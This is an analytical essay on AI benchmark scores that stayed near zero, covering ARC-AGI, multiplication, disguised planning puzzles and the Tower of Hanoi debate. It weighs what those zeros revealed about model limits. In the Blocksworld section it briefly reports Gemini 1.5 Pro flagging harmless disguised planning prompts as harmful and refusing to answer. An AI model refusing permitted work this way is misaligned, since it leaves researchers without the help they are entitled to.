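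The success of brute force supports Chollet's view that language models lacked something simple. It also shows that simple methods could solve much of the benchmark. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* notes that most ARC-AGI-1 puzzles need only one or two steps of reasoning, so a short program is often enough. A language model that could search even crudely might solve many of them.

Ryan Greenblatt's system showed this in June 2024 using GPT-4o, a model that anyone could pay to use. For each puzzle, the system searched through about 2,000 Python programs written by GPT-4o and asked the model to repair the most promising failures. It scored 43% on the semi-private set and 42% on the public evaluation set.

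GPT-4o must have contributed a lot to that score. Brute-force systems choose from a short list of operations that people wrote for these puzzles. Greenblatt's programs were in ordinary Python, where a random program would almost never do anything useful, so the ideas had to come from GPT-4o. Good ideas could still have been rare, since a search through 2,000 programs can find a correct one that a single attempt would almost always miss.

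ARC Prize notes that accuracy in Greenblatt's tests rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of programs doubled, so returns diminished sharply. Chollet and colleagues estimated that this approach would need about 100 million programs per puzzle to reach 85%. That is nearly 16 doublings from where Greenblatt stopped, with accuracy rising less than three percentage points per doubling.

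Others soon did better. Jeremy Berman scored 53.6% on the semi-private set by using Claude 3.5 Sonnet in an evolutionary search, which generates many candidate solutions and builds on the best of them. In *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*, he says he wondered whether existing models already had the understanding they needed and just needed to be pushed hard enough.

The models that scored zero or near zero had to answer in one go, without testing their answers first. The same models did much better inside a system that proposed answers, checked them and chose between them. This is consistent with Chollet's view, because the surrounding system supplied the step he said the models lacked. He had also suggested in 2019 that a learned model guiding a program search could solve the benchmark. But GPT-4o's 5% didn't show that systems built on language models were far from success.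 By mid-2024, one such system had already solved more than 40% of the puzzles.

### What the flat record left open

Chollet was right that the method had to change, but he could not tell from the repeated near-zero scores when it would. ARC Prize's statements in the months before o3 show how little his diagnosis helped in predicting the timing.

In September 2024, ARC Prize analysed OpenAI's o1 models and recognised that they could combine learned pieces by writing and refining a chain of thought, the ability Chollet had said was missing. Yet it concluded that o1 was still matching patterns from its training, that such systems would struggle with puzzles requiring entirely new reasoning, and that new ideas were needed. This view was reasonable given the scores available, since o1-preview had barely beaten Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Three months later, Chollet wrote that the o-series models had fixed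 the problem.

Chollet and colleagues made a similar judgement in their report on the 2024 contest, which describes the benchmark as still unbeaten on 5 December. They argued that five months of failed attempts to beat it, despite a $600,000 grand prize, were "strong evidence that the solution does not yet exist". ARC Prize announced the o3 result on 20 December.

The contest was good evidence of what its entrants could do, but months of public failure there reveal little about what a company may have working in private. Each main entry had to run within 12 hours on a single graphics processor, using about $10 worth of computing power, and even the more generous second leaderboard had a $10,000 limit. OpenAI had no need to enter, and a $600,000 prize was unlikely to tempt it to reveal an unreleased model. According to the report, the leading companies no longer publish most of their research.

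Better evidence about timing came from sources other than the scores. The same report predicted that every leading AI system would adopt program synthesis and related kinds of search within 12 to 24 months. After o3, Chollet also recalled that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had hinted in June 2023 at research along these lines. In the worked example in the previous section, once the zeros had accumulated, the forecast depended mainly on the chance of a new method, and estimating that chance required this kind of information.

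The flat scores also could not show that progress towards AGI had stalled between 2020 and early 2024, though Chollet and colleagues attributed them to such a stall. On Chollet's own account, solving a new puzzle takes both knowledge and the ability to recombine it, and the large models of those years had more than enough knowledge. If success requires both, improving one may leave the score at zero until the other arrives, even though the improvement will matter once it does.

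Running GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-4o in Greenblatt's system could show whether those years had brought any progress. If the later models scored much higher, then increasing their size and training data had been helping, even though the direct scores didn't reflect it.

### ARC-AGI-2

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It kept the coloured grids but made the puzzles harder for both search and reasoning models, often by combining several rules. For example, a similarly hard version of the falling-cells puzzle might make cells fall down if the border is red and sideways if it is blue, then recolour them according to a key in the corner. People still succeeded in about three-quarters of their attempts, and ARC Prize kept only puzzles that at least two members of the public had solved.

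In May 2025, *ARC-AGI-2* listed models near zero again, with o3 at 3.0% and both o1-pro and Claude 3.7 at 0.9%. ARC Prize treated any score below 5% as noise. The brute-force program that had won the 2020 contest scored 1.6%, higher than o1-pro and Claude 3.7.

This time the low scores didn't last long. The winner of the 2025 contest, which closed in November, scored 24% on the private puzzles at a cost of $0.20 each. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% at $0.81 per puzzle. The company Poetiq raised that to 54%, at $31 per puzzle, by putting the model in a *refinement loop*, a harness that repeatedly checks an attempted solution and asks for a better one. The best score reached 84.6% by February 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* gives 90.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in July, and the highest score in ARC Prize's *Results* is 95.8%, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2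 on 17 November 2026.

The GPT models took about four years to go from 0% to 5% on ARC-AGI-1, while the best score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 3% to 84.6% in about nine months. Did another change of method cause the second rise?

The refinement loop, which Chollet and colleagues call the defining theme of 2025, was already in use in 2024, when Greenblatt's system proposed programs, tested them and repaired the failures. The 2025 contest winner extended the previous year's winning entry and added large numbers of artificial puzzles to its training. The commercial models were still reasoning models, but they could do far more reasoning on a puzzle when allowed to. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens, while a version called Deep Think used 138,000. Developers publish too little about their training to rule out an important new technique, but no publicly known change is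 comparable to the one from GPT-4o to o3.

The scores also suggest that ARC-AGI-2 presented no separate barrier. If solving one ARC-AGI-2 puzzle were as hard as solving five ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in a row, a model's ARC-AGI-2 score would be its ARC-AGI-1 score, as a proportion, raised to the fifth power. For o3, that gives 0.53^5, or about 4%, close to its actual score of 3.0%. The table shows the same calculation for o3 and for six models in ARC Prize's results from October and November 2026.

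| Model | ARC-AGI-1 score | Fifth power of that score | Actual ARC-AGI-2 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 22.7% | 0.1% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI o3, medium setting (2025) | 53.0% | 4% | 3.0% |
| Reflection Beam 1.0 | 74.0% | 22% | 23.5% |
| Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Mini | 84.5% | 43% | 49.3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 56% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.5% | 75% | 78.1% |
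| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 93% | 95.8% |

Five is a whole number that fits the scores. It has no theoretical basis and doesn't show that the puzzles have five steps. The rule also doesn't fit every system. The Tiny Recursive Model, a very small network that won a prize in 2025, scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, where the rule gives about 2%. But for models from several companies, ARC-AGI-2 scores generally stay near zero until a model solves well over half of ARC-AGI-1, and then they rise quickly.

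On this reading, o3's 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2 was what one would expect from a model that was partway to solving such puzzles, on a test where each remaining weakness lowered the score several times over. GPT-4o's 5% on ARC-AGI-1 was different because there was a specific reason to think the method itself was at fault. Distinguishing the two cases requires evidence beyond the scores, above all how the same model did on an easier version of the task. A forecaster in May 2025 who knew that o3 had scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 had good reason to expect the second run of near-zero scores to be short.

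In January 2026, after the fast rise in scores, Chollet and colleagues judged that reaching the public contest's 85% target was mainly an engineering problem, but that solving the puzzles as efficiently as people do would still require new scientific ideas.

### Practice on similar puzzles

In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet and colleagues now explain the limits of reasoning models differently. They argue that these models do well when their training covered enough knowledge of the subject and answers can also be checked reliably. They believe human reasoning does not depend on subject knowledge in the same way. On this view, a reasoning model can adapt to a new puzzle only if it is fairly close to things the model already knows.

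ARC puzzles meet both conditions. As *ARC-AGI-3* explains, a developer could ask a model to invent new puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this millions of times would cover so many possible rules that few hidden puzzles would be truly unfamiliar, even though the model had never seen the test itself.

Chollet and colleagues believe something like this happened with both benchmarks, whether or not developers intended it. Their main evidence is a test of Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained only digits and did not mention ARC or colours, but the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses for those digits. This is convincing evidence that the model's training data included ARC material, but much weaker evidence that this explains the score, because the public puzzles and discussions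 of them have been online for years and a model could learn the colour code from them without much practice at solving the puzzles. The team acknowledges that it can't measure the size of the effect.

There is also a risk of explaining every result after the fact, by crediting a model's success to training that covered the subject and blaming its failure on training that covered too little of it. Testing this idea would require estimating the coverage before seeing the score. Another test would keep the rules of the hidden puzzles but present them in an unfamiliar form, perhaps as arrangements of words or sounds. A model that had learned to reason about such rules in general should score almost as well, while one that relied on practice with ARC grids should score much worse.

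If the team is right, a zero on a new kind of test is partly a sign that nobody has yet trained models for it, and publishing the test gives developers a reason to do so and examples to copy. These zeros should not last long when practice tasks are easy to make and answers are easy to check, as with coloured grids. They could last much longer on tasks where neither is true. ARC Prize has concluded that hidden test tasks should differ in kind from the published examples, and it abandoned fixed grids altogether for ARC-AGI-3, an interactive test it released in March 2026.

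## Multiplication and disguised planning puzzles: failures with a stated cause

Chollet explained the failures on ARC-AGI-1 in general terms. Scores also stayed flat on ordinary multiplication and on planning puzzles whose objects and actions have strange names. For each of these tasks, researchers named a cause specific enough to imply which changes would end the failures and which would make no difference.

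### Multiplication, digit by digit

Anyone who has learned long multiplication can multiply numbers of any length, given enough paper, but the language models of 2023 could not. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on multiplying numbers of up to five digits. With two three-digit numbers, ChatGPT was right 55% of the time and GPT-4 59%. On the largest problems, accuracy fell almost to zero.

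Lack of training was an obvious possible explanation, so the researchers trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became nearly perfect at problems of the sizes it had trained on but still failed at larger ones. Training on fully worked solutions gave the same result. Because networks sometimes learn a general rule late, the researchers then kept training long after the scores had levelled off. This cost $90,000 and did not improve results on the larger problems.

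They concluded that the models were matching fragments of calculations they had seen, without learning the procedure. In 347 × 682 = 236,654, for example, the final 4 depends only on the 7 and the 2, and the first digit depends mostly on the 3 and the 6. A model can learn such associations without learning to multiply, and these models' answers showed that they had done so. The middle digits depend on almost every digit of both numbers, so such associations can't produce them. Small errors also compound as a calculation gets longer.

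Dziri and colleagues then made the stronger claim that telling a language model to write out its steps could not overcome the limits of producing an answer one token at a time, without a view of the whole task.

### Why one pass can do only so much

A mathematical result from the year before suggested that written steps should help a great deal. The result depends on how a *transformer*, the type of network behind almost all language models, works. The network turns each token into a list of numbers and sends the lists through a stack of layers. Within a layer, all positions gather information from other positions and update their lists at the same time. Only the next layer can build on the results. Developers fix the number of layers when they design the model, so a longer question leads to more calculation within each layer but no more layers in sequence.

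Suppose five cups stand in a row and each instruction in a list swaps two of them. A person finds the final order by following the swaps one at a time, so 100 swaps take 100 steps. A model that must give the final order at once has the same number of rounds of computation for 100 swaps as for three.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) formalized this intuition in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proving that one pass through a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC0. These are the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve if each component may take any number of inputs and count how many are on. Planning in general is outside this class, and solving systems of linear equations probably is too. No single transformer can solve such problems at every length in one pass, whatever its size or training.

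The theorem concerns only exact solutions, on inputs above some unspecified length. It assumes that the numbers inside the model have limited precision, which grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, and many of its examples depend on unproved conjectures. In the cups example, a model could combine neighbouring swaps into pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, which takes seven rounds for 128 swaps and 20 for a million. Large models have dozens of layers, so the theorem alone gives no reason to expect them to fail on any list of swaps that a person would type.

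Merrill and Sabharwal also point out that the theorem doesn't cover a model that reads its own earlier output. A model does this when it writes a chain of thought, because each token it writes becomes part of the input to the next pass. It can write down the order of the cups after the first swap, read that back, apply the second swap and write again. Each pass then does one easy step, and the number of passes grows with the number of swaps.

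Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved that a transformer that writes out T steps can do any calculation that a circuit with T components can. The number of steps has to grow fast enough as the problem gets larger. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), a chain that grows only logarithmically with the input's length adds little to what a transformer can compute, while one that grows in proportion to it adds more.

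Li and colleagues also trained transformers on tasks of both kinds. Finding whether a row of 0s and 1s has an odd or even total needed only one layer, because a network can count the 1s all at once. The transformers solved tasks that seem to require working in sequence, such as a version of the cups, only with a very deep network, or not at all. When they wrote out their steps, a few layers were enough.

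These proofs weaken the claim that written steps cannot help, but they only show what some transformer could do. Dziri and colleagues measured how GPT-3 performed after a particular kind of training, and a network may not learn a procedure in training even if it has the capacity to carry it out.

### Does the theorem explain the failures?

The theorem does not explain the multiplication failures, because multiplication is in TC0. Both *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) and *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) make this point. People carry digits from right to left when they multiply on paper, but a circuit can form all the digit products at once and add them up in a fixed number of rounds.

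*Lower Bounds* notes that a single pass cannot perform multiplication if the model instead rounds every internal number to a fixed number of bits, as Li and colleagues assume. This version is arguably more realistic, because real hardware uses a fixed number of bits. But it also applies only to sufficiently long numbers, and neither version explains why GPT-4 struggled with three digits and failed with five.

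Other researchers have looked for the cause in how models learn. In *Lower Bounds*, transformers that did not write out their steps could not multiply numbers of new lengths. They had most trouble with the middle digits of the product, which change when almost any input digit changes. Transformers learn addition far more easily, and no digit of a sum depends on so many input digits at once.

*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) attributes the failure to the usual training method. It examines a transformer that can multiply without writing out its steps. The model was trained with *implicit chain of thought*, which starts with written steps in the training examples and gradually removes them. The researchers found that the model had learned the long-range connections between digits that multiplication needs and that ordinary training does not encourage.

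*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the failure to the notation instead. Writing a number as a string of digits puts digits that must interact far apart. When the digit products form a two-dimensional grid, each step needs only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 parameters can do the multiplication.

These two papers disagree about the cause, but on both accounts the failures of 2023 were a limit of the method. Writing out the steps can overcome that limit, and a transformer trained with implicit chain of thought overcame it without written steps.

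### Multiplication with written steps

Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, tested eight leading models on calculations with up to 15 significant digits, far more than Dziri and colleagues tried. Models that answered without reasoning first did very poorly on multiplication, and none of them averaged more than 60% of the digits right before the first mistake. Performance improved only when models could write many reasoning tokens. The researchers told the models not to use calculators but could not check whether the commercial ones used them anyway, so they treat those scores as upper bounds.

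This improvement counts against the claim that written steps cannot solve the problem. As far as outsiders know, the newer models still produce one token at a time. The difference is that developers trained them to write long working and use it, whereas in 2023 researchers could only ask for working or give models examples to copy. However, the method uses many tokens. Multiplying two 15-digit numbers by hand takes 225 single-digit products plus the additions, and Kreitner and colleagues found that models wrote between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens for a single calculation.

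*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) suggests how reinforcement learning can turn a zero into a near-perfect score. The researchers trained transformers on multiplication problems, only some of which, for example 10% or 25%, included full working. When the models always chose the most probable next token, their accuracy was about zero, presumably because they copied the more common examples, which gave only the answer. When they chose tokens at random according to their probabilities, accuracy in some runs was about equal to the share of examples with working. Reinforcement learning then raised accuracy to 100%. In those runs the models could already multiply before reinforcement learning, and sampling several answers per problem would have revealed this.

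*Mathematical Computation and Reasoning Errors by Large Language Models* (2025) reports a small test in which models solved ten multiplications of two five-digit numbers, three times each. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, was right in four of its 30 runs, while DeepSeek-V3, the model it was meant to improve on, was right in 28. This shows that training a model to reason does not guarantee that it will multiply correctly. It is not evidence against written steps, because V3 can also write out its working.

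Models also still depend on familiar material. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) compares ordinary arithmetic with arithmetic in base 7, where the digits stop at 6 and "10" means seven. Long multiplication follows the same procedure in both, but people almost never write in base 7. Reasoning models had 32 attempts at each problem. They eventually solved every ordinary addition problem, and base-7 multiplication had the largest share of unsolved problems. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 left 6% of the base-7 multiplication problems unsolved with three-digit numbers and 74% with four-digit numbers. A model that had fully learned the procedure should lose much less accuracy when only the base changes, so Dziri and colleagues' idea that models match familiar fragments still explains some failures.

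### Multiplication without written steps

If the single-pass account is right, models that aren't allowed to write out steps should still fail as problems grow, and they do. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) limited five small models to ten tokens each, enough for only the answer. Google's Gemma 4 E2B correctly answered 40% of two-digit by two-digit multiplication problems, 2.6% of three-digit by three-digit problems and 0.8% of three-digit by four-digit problems.

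The wrong answers were often close. Those from Alibaba's Qwen3.5-2B were off by an average of 1.1%. When the model got the tens digit wrong, it still got whether the digit was odd or even right 93% of the time, compared with 44% by chance. For this model, the all-or-nothing score hides a partial calculation, although the other model families showed no sign of this odd-even pattern.

Larger models can do more in one pass, but they have the same weakness. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 leading models that had to answer immediately. With ten solved examples in the prompt, Qwen3.5-397B got 90.6% of problems with two four-digit numbers right. It scored close to 0% on problems with five to seven nested arithmetic operations. GPT-4's 59% on three-digit multiplication came from a different set-up, so the comparison is rough,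 but failures now seem to start at longer numbers.

*measuring no cot math time horizon*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, finds a similar trend in competition mathematics. It measures how long people need for problems that a model answers correctly half the time without written steps. For the best model, the time was 3.5 minutes, and it had been doubling about every nine months. With written steps, comparable figures for software tasks were doubling every four to six months. Progress without written steps is consistent with the theorem, which implies only that a given model must fail at some length. A run of zero scores at one length can therefore end even if models never write out their steps.

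A stricter test of the theory needs a task on which one pass should do no better than guessing. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) used puzzles much like the cups. In the hardest, each instruction rearranges five objects in one of 60 allowed ways, so a guess is right less than 2% of the time. Small transformers that wrote out the running result solved lists of every length tested, up to 128 instructions. When the researchers deleted the written steps and asked for the answer, accuracy fell to chance, and the same happened after reinforcement learning. Models that had never learned to write steps did well only on short lists, though those with more layers could handle longer ones.

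He and colleagues also deleted the chain of thought from reasoning models working on competition mathematics, which lowered their scores by 52 to 82 percentage points. This is weaker evidence for the theorem, since nobody knows how well a model could do on those problems in one pass, and removing the chain may disrupt a model trained to rely on it. Shuffling the chain's sentences did no harm, but shuffling its individual tokens lowered scores as much as deleting it. The models evidently needed the content of the chain, and extra time or space alone would not have been enough.

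### The same puzzle under three sets of names

Planning puzzles allow a more direct test for a cause. In *Blocksworld*, a hand must rearrange blocks on a table into given stacks. It can move only one block at a time, and only a block with nothing on top of it. PlanBench, a benchmark that Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University developed in 2022, includes 600 such problems, with three to five blocks and solutions of two to 16 steps.

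*Mystery Blocksworld* presents the same problems in misleading words. Picking up a block becomes "attack", for example, and "b is on c" becomes "b craves c". A third version uses random strings. The prompt gives all the rules each time, so the solver needs no outside knowledge. This is one plan in all three versions, for a puzzle that starts with the blue block on the orange one and asks for the reverse:

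| Plain | Misleading names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| unstack blue from orange | feast b from c | wio5amhq7814n006 1 2 |
| put down blue | succumb b | kip9uw781pv62umn 1 |
| pick up orange | attack c | u64y1a9apusmslxb 2 |
| stack orange on blue | overcome c from b | j4gv801gnu2it0yj 2 1 |

*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) collected two years of results and added results for OpenAI's first reasoning models a week after their release. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests. The table shows scores for prompts without a worked example. Fast Downward is a classical planner, a program written to search for plans.

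| System | Plain | Misleading names | Random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35% | 0.2% | |
| Claude 3 Opus | 59% | 0% | |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 63% | 0.8% | |
| o1-mini | 57% | 19.1% | 3.5% |
| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% | 37.3% |
| Fast Downward | 100% | 100% | 100% |

No language model before o1 reached 5% on Mystery Blocksworld, even with a worked example in the prompt, and the group reports zeros for earlier models on the random version. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro has no score because it flagged the Mystery prompts as harmful and refused to answer them. Counting those refusals as failures would have produced a zero that had nothing to do with planning.

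### What the paired test reveals

Llama 3.1 405B solved 63% of plain Blocksworld problems but only 0.8% of the disguised ones in Mystery Blocksworld. Only the names differ between the two versions, so they must be responsible for the drop. A zero on Mystery Blocksworld alone could have many causes: the model might be unable to search for a plan, lose track of the blocks, misread the rules or give its answer in the wrong form. But the plain version requires the same skills, since its plans have the same length and follow the same rules, so none of these weaknesses can account for the 0.8% score.

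Comparing a model's results on plain Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld is a controlled experiment that needs only one model. The comparison showed that success on the plain version depended on familiar words, and another generation scoring zero on the disguised version would have added little. Training text contains many descriptions of people stacking things on tables, but few if any of attacking a planet to restore harmony, which is how the disguised version words its problems.

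The names could lower scores by failing to bring up the right associations or by bringing up the wrong ones. Earlier models also failed with random strings, which have no misleading associations, so misleading words can't be the whole problem. Random names were harder than misleading ones for o1-preview. The group created the random version in case o1 had been trained on the published Mystery names, and the lower score fits that suspicion. But the two prompts also had different formats, so this comparison isolates the effect of the names less well than the one between plain and misleading names.

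The group then gave GPT-4 a key that explained each strange word in terms of blocks. If the model could translate the puzzle and then plan, it should have done about as well as on the plain version, where it solved about 35% of the problems. With the key, it solved 10%. The group calls this a very small improvement, though the key could not have been expected to raise the score much above 35%. GPT-4 achieved under a third of the possible gain, which still suggests that it had trouble combining translation and planning, even though it could do each separately.

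The original tests also put the earlier models at a disadvantage by requiring a plan in a set format. This left them little room to translate the puzzle before answering, while o1-preview could do so in its hidden chain of thought. However, the same group had found that prompting older models for a chain of thought helped unreliably and stopped helping as planning problems grew.

### Retrieval, reasoning and longer plans

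Kambhampati's group describes ordinary language models as *approximate retrievers*. On this view, which resembles Chollet's, a model produces a plan by adapting plans it has read, so it fails when a puzzle's wording no longer leads it to them. The group calls o1 an approximate reasoner and regards it as fundamentally different from earlier models. The group's best guess was that o1 was a modified GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning to choose useful reasoning steps, with a new way of adjusting how much it reasoned on each problem.

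The single-pass theorem does not explain these zeros well. Merrill and Sabharwal list planning among the problems that one pass cannot solve in general, but five blocks can form only 501 arrangements of stacks. The simple procedure of putting every block on the table and rebuilding the stacks from the bottom also always works. The task was therefore easy by the theorem's standards, and models failed it only when it was disguised.

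The disguise still lowered o1-preview's accuracy sharply, which also fell from 94% to 52% when the group disguised a second set of puzzles, about delivering packages. Even without a disguise, its accuracy began to drop on plans of more than ten steps. It solved only 23.6% of 110 plain Blocksworld problems with six to 20 blocks, whose shortest solutions took 20 to 40 steps.

Compounding errors alone cannot explain that drop. If o1-preview had made mistakes at a constant rate per step, its 97.8% on plans of at least two steps would imply at least 64% on plans of 40 steps (0.978^20). Either each step became harder as the number of blocks grew, or something else intervened. One possible cause is a cap on the length of the chain of thought. Valmeekam and colleagues noticed that the number of tokens o1-preview used levelled off on harder problems, and suspected a limit in the early version they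 tested. If they were right, the drop is what one would expect from the theory of written steps when the problem grows but the number of written steps does not.

The model also had trouble recognising unsolvable problems. The group altered 100 problems so that no plan could reach the goal. Of these, o1-preview identified 27 as unsolvable but gave a complete plan for 54, which would be unexpected from a system that searches properly.

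More recent models have closed much of the gap. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports results on four sets of PlanBench problems, including Mystery Blocksworld and a disguised version of the delivery puzzles. Without help, Google's Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97%, with little variation across sets, while GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6% and varied much more. GPT-5.4 scored 100% on three sets and over 90% on the fourth in a pipeline where language models write the problem in PDDL, a formal planning language, for a planner to solve. It did much worse alone.

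PlanBench has been public since 2022, so recent models may have seen the Mystery names in training. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) partly addresses this concern by disguising Blocksworld under several new sets of names. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, did well with most of them. When it solved a disguised puzzle, it typically wrote 15,000 to 20,000 tokens, far more than for a plain one, and its internal representations of the strange names adapted as it wrote. This fits the idea that a reasoning model can work out what unfamiliar words mean during an attempt. Smaller models based on DeepSeek-R1 still did badly, so being a reasoning model is not enough here either.

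### How exact the explanations were

All three explanations implied that some changes would help and others would not. They differ in how much they risked.

| Explanation | Should not help | Should help | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dziri and colleagues: models match fragments and errors compound | More practice, written steps | Separate planning modules, refining the answer | Written steps helped greatly once developers trained models to use them, but accuracy still falls with length |
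| Merrill and Sabharwal: one pass does a bounded amount of work in sequence | Any training, if the model must answer at once | Written steps that grow with the problem | Confirmed on puzzles like the cups, but too loose to predict where multiplication fails |
| Kambhampati's group: models retrieve and adapt | Larger models of the same kind, a translation key | An outside program that checks each plan | Size and the key helped little, checking raised scores, and reasoning models then improved without it |

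The theorem gave the most exact explanation. On puzzles like the cups, it implies that any model without its written steps will score at chance, which is what He and colleagues found. Before anyone had built a reasoning model, it also identified the change that would matter. It did not show whether training would ever produce a model that used written steps well, and GPT-3's failure on worked solutions was a fair reason in 2023 to doubt that it would.

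Dziri and colleagues had experimental evidence for a limit of one kind of training, but they wrongly described it as something closer to a limit in principle for all models that write one token at a time.

The retrieval account correctly predicted that larger models alone would make little progress on the disguised puzzles. The group had also shown that adding a program to check each plan could raise a language model's score to 82% on a subset of plain Blocksworld problems. But the account does not predict how large the gap between plain and disguised puzzles should be, so almost any gap is compatible with it. It also became harder to test when o1 appeared, because the group classed o1 as a new kind of system. The group had good reason to do this, since OpenAI had changed how it trained and ran the model, but the group also guessed that o1 was still a language model underneath. As with Chollet's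 later account of training coverage, the retrieval account can be tested only if someone classifies each new model before seeing its score.

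## Tower of Hanoi and SWE-bench: zeros caused by the test items

A classical planner solved every Blocksworld problem, so flaws in the problems don't explain the models' failures. In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported zeros on another set of planning puzzles, some of which had no solution. A critic then overstated the problem by attributing nearly all the failures to the test.

### Puzzles that grow until the model fails

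Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles that they could make harder one piece at a time.

| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution | Where scores fell to zero or nearly zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of N disks to another peg, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2^N − 1 moves | 8 or 9 disks (255 or 511 moves) |
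| Checker Jumping | Swap N red and N blue checkers in a row that has one empty space | (N + 1)² − 1 moves | 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Take N actors and their N agents across a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | 11 moves for 3 pairs | 3 pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of N blocks | Grows roughly in line with N | About 30 blocks |

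The Tower of Hanoi tests covered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its reasoning mode, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model based on R1, and OpenAI's o3-mini at two settings. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size, so a score of zero is still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 11%. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. On medium-sized puzzles, reasoning models did better than their non-reasoning versions, but both scored zero on large enough puzzles.

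Models also wrote longer reasoning as the puzzles grew, but near the size at which they began to fail, they started writing less, even though they had most of their token allowance left. The effect was strongest in o3-mini. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

The reasoning models all came out in January and February 2025, so these zeros show where the models of one period failed, not repeated failure by successive generations. The researchers could also produce a zero by adding disks. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so any system that has to write out every move will fail at some size, as would a careful person with a pencil. The size at which failures began and the reason for them therefore matter more than the zeros themselves.

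### The case against the zeros

Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, first objecting that a full list of moves may not fit within the 64,000-token limit. At about ten tokens per move, 12 disks need roughly 41,000 tokens and 13 need 82,000. A zero at 13 disks or more therefore reflects a limit of the test.

The output limit cannot explain the zeros at eight disks, where a solution takes only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges that the scores collapsed well before the limit and suggests that the models misjudged how much they could write and stopped early. One model's output broke off with a remark about not making the answer too long, but a single example does not show how often this happened.

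The objection to River Crossing is much stronger. With a boat that holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, yet Apple tested such sizes and counted every attempt as a failure. Its simulator checked whether a proposed list of moves was legal and reached the goal, so it rejected every answer but gave no sign that the puzzle was impossible. A computer could have established this for six pairs in under a second, because twelve people and a boat can be arranged across two banks in at most 8,192 (2^13) ways.

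Lawsen adds that the models got zeros for correctly recognising these puzzles as unsolvable, but gives no example of a model doing so. It would be surprising if the models recognised them reliably, because o1-preview had identified only 27 of 100 unsolvable Blocksworld problems.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, and they nearly always wrote a correct one. Lawsen says there were too few trials for firm statistics. The bigger problem is that writing the program is a different task from working through the 32,767 moves it would print. The standard program appears in many textbooks, and a model can reproduce it without being able to carry out the moves.

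### Apple's reply

In a revised version of the paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They say they made the second change because larger puzzles need a boat for four, which changes the structure of the problem. They do not plainly say that the puzzles they had set were impossible.

Their defence of the remaining results is better. Models already failed River Crossing at three pairs, which everyone agrees is solvable in 11 moves. In Tower of Hanoi, the first wrong move usually came early, around move 40 of 255 with eight disks. At Lawsen's rate of ten tokens per move, the model had written only about 400 tokens of its answer by then, so it had not reached its token limit.

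DeepSeek-R1 did slightly worse when it always chose the most probable next token, scoring zero at eight disks, where it had scored 18.2% with random choices. This rules out bad luck in choosing tokens as the cause, but errors can still build up over a long list of moves when the most probable token is wrong.

The researchers' argument that models struggle even to carry out given steps is also weaker than it looks. They based it on a test in which they gave the models a method for solving Tower of Hanoi, and the scores hardly changed. Critics objected that models already know that method, so the researchers repeated the test with Checker Jumping and got the same result. But the method they supplied for Checker Jumping is a search that tries each possible move and backs up after a dead end. It doesn't specify which move to make, so the model still had to do most of the work of finding the solution.

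### Which failures held up

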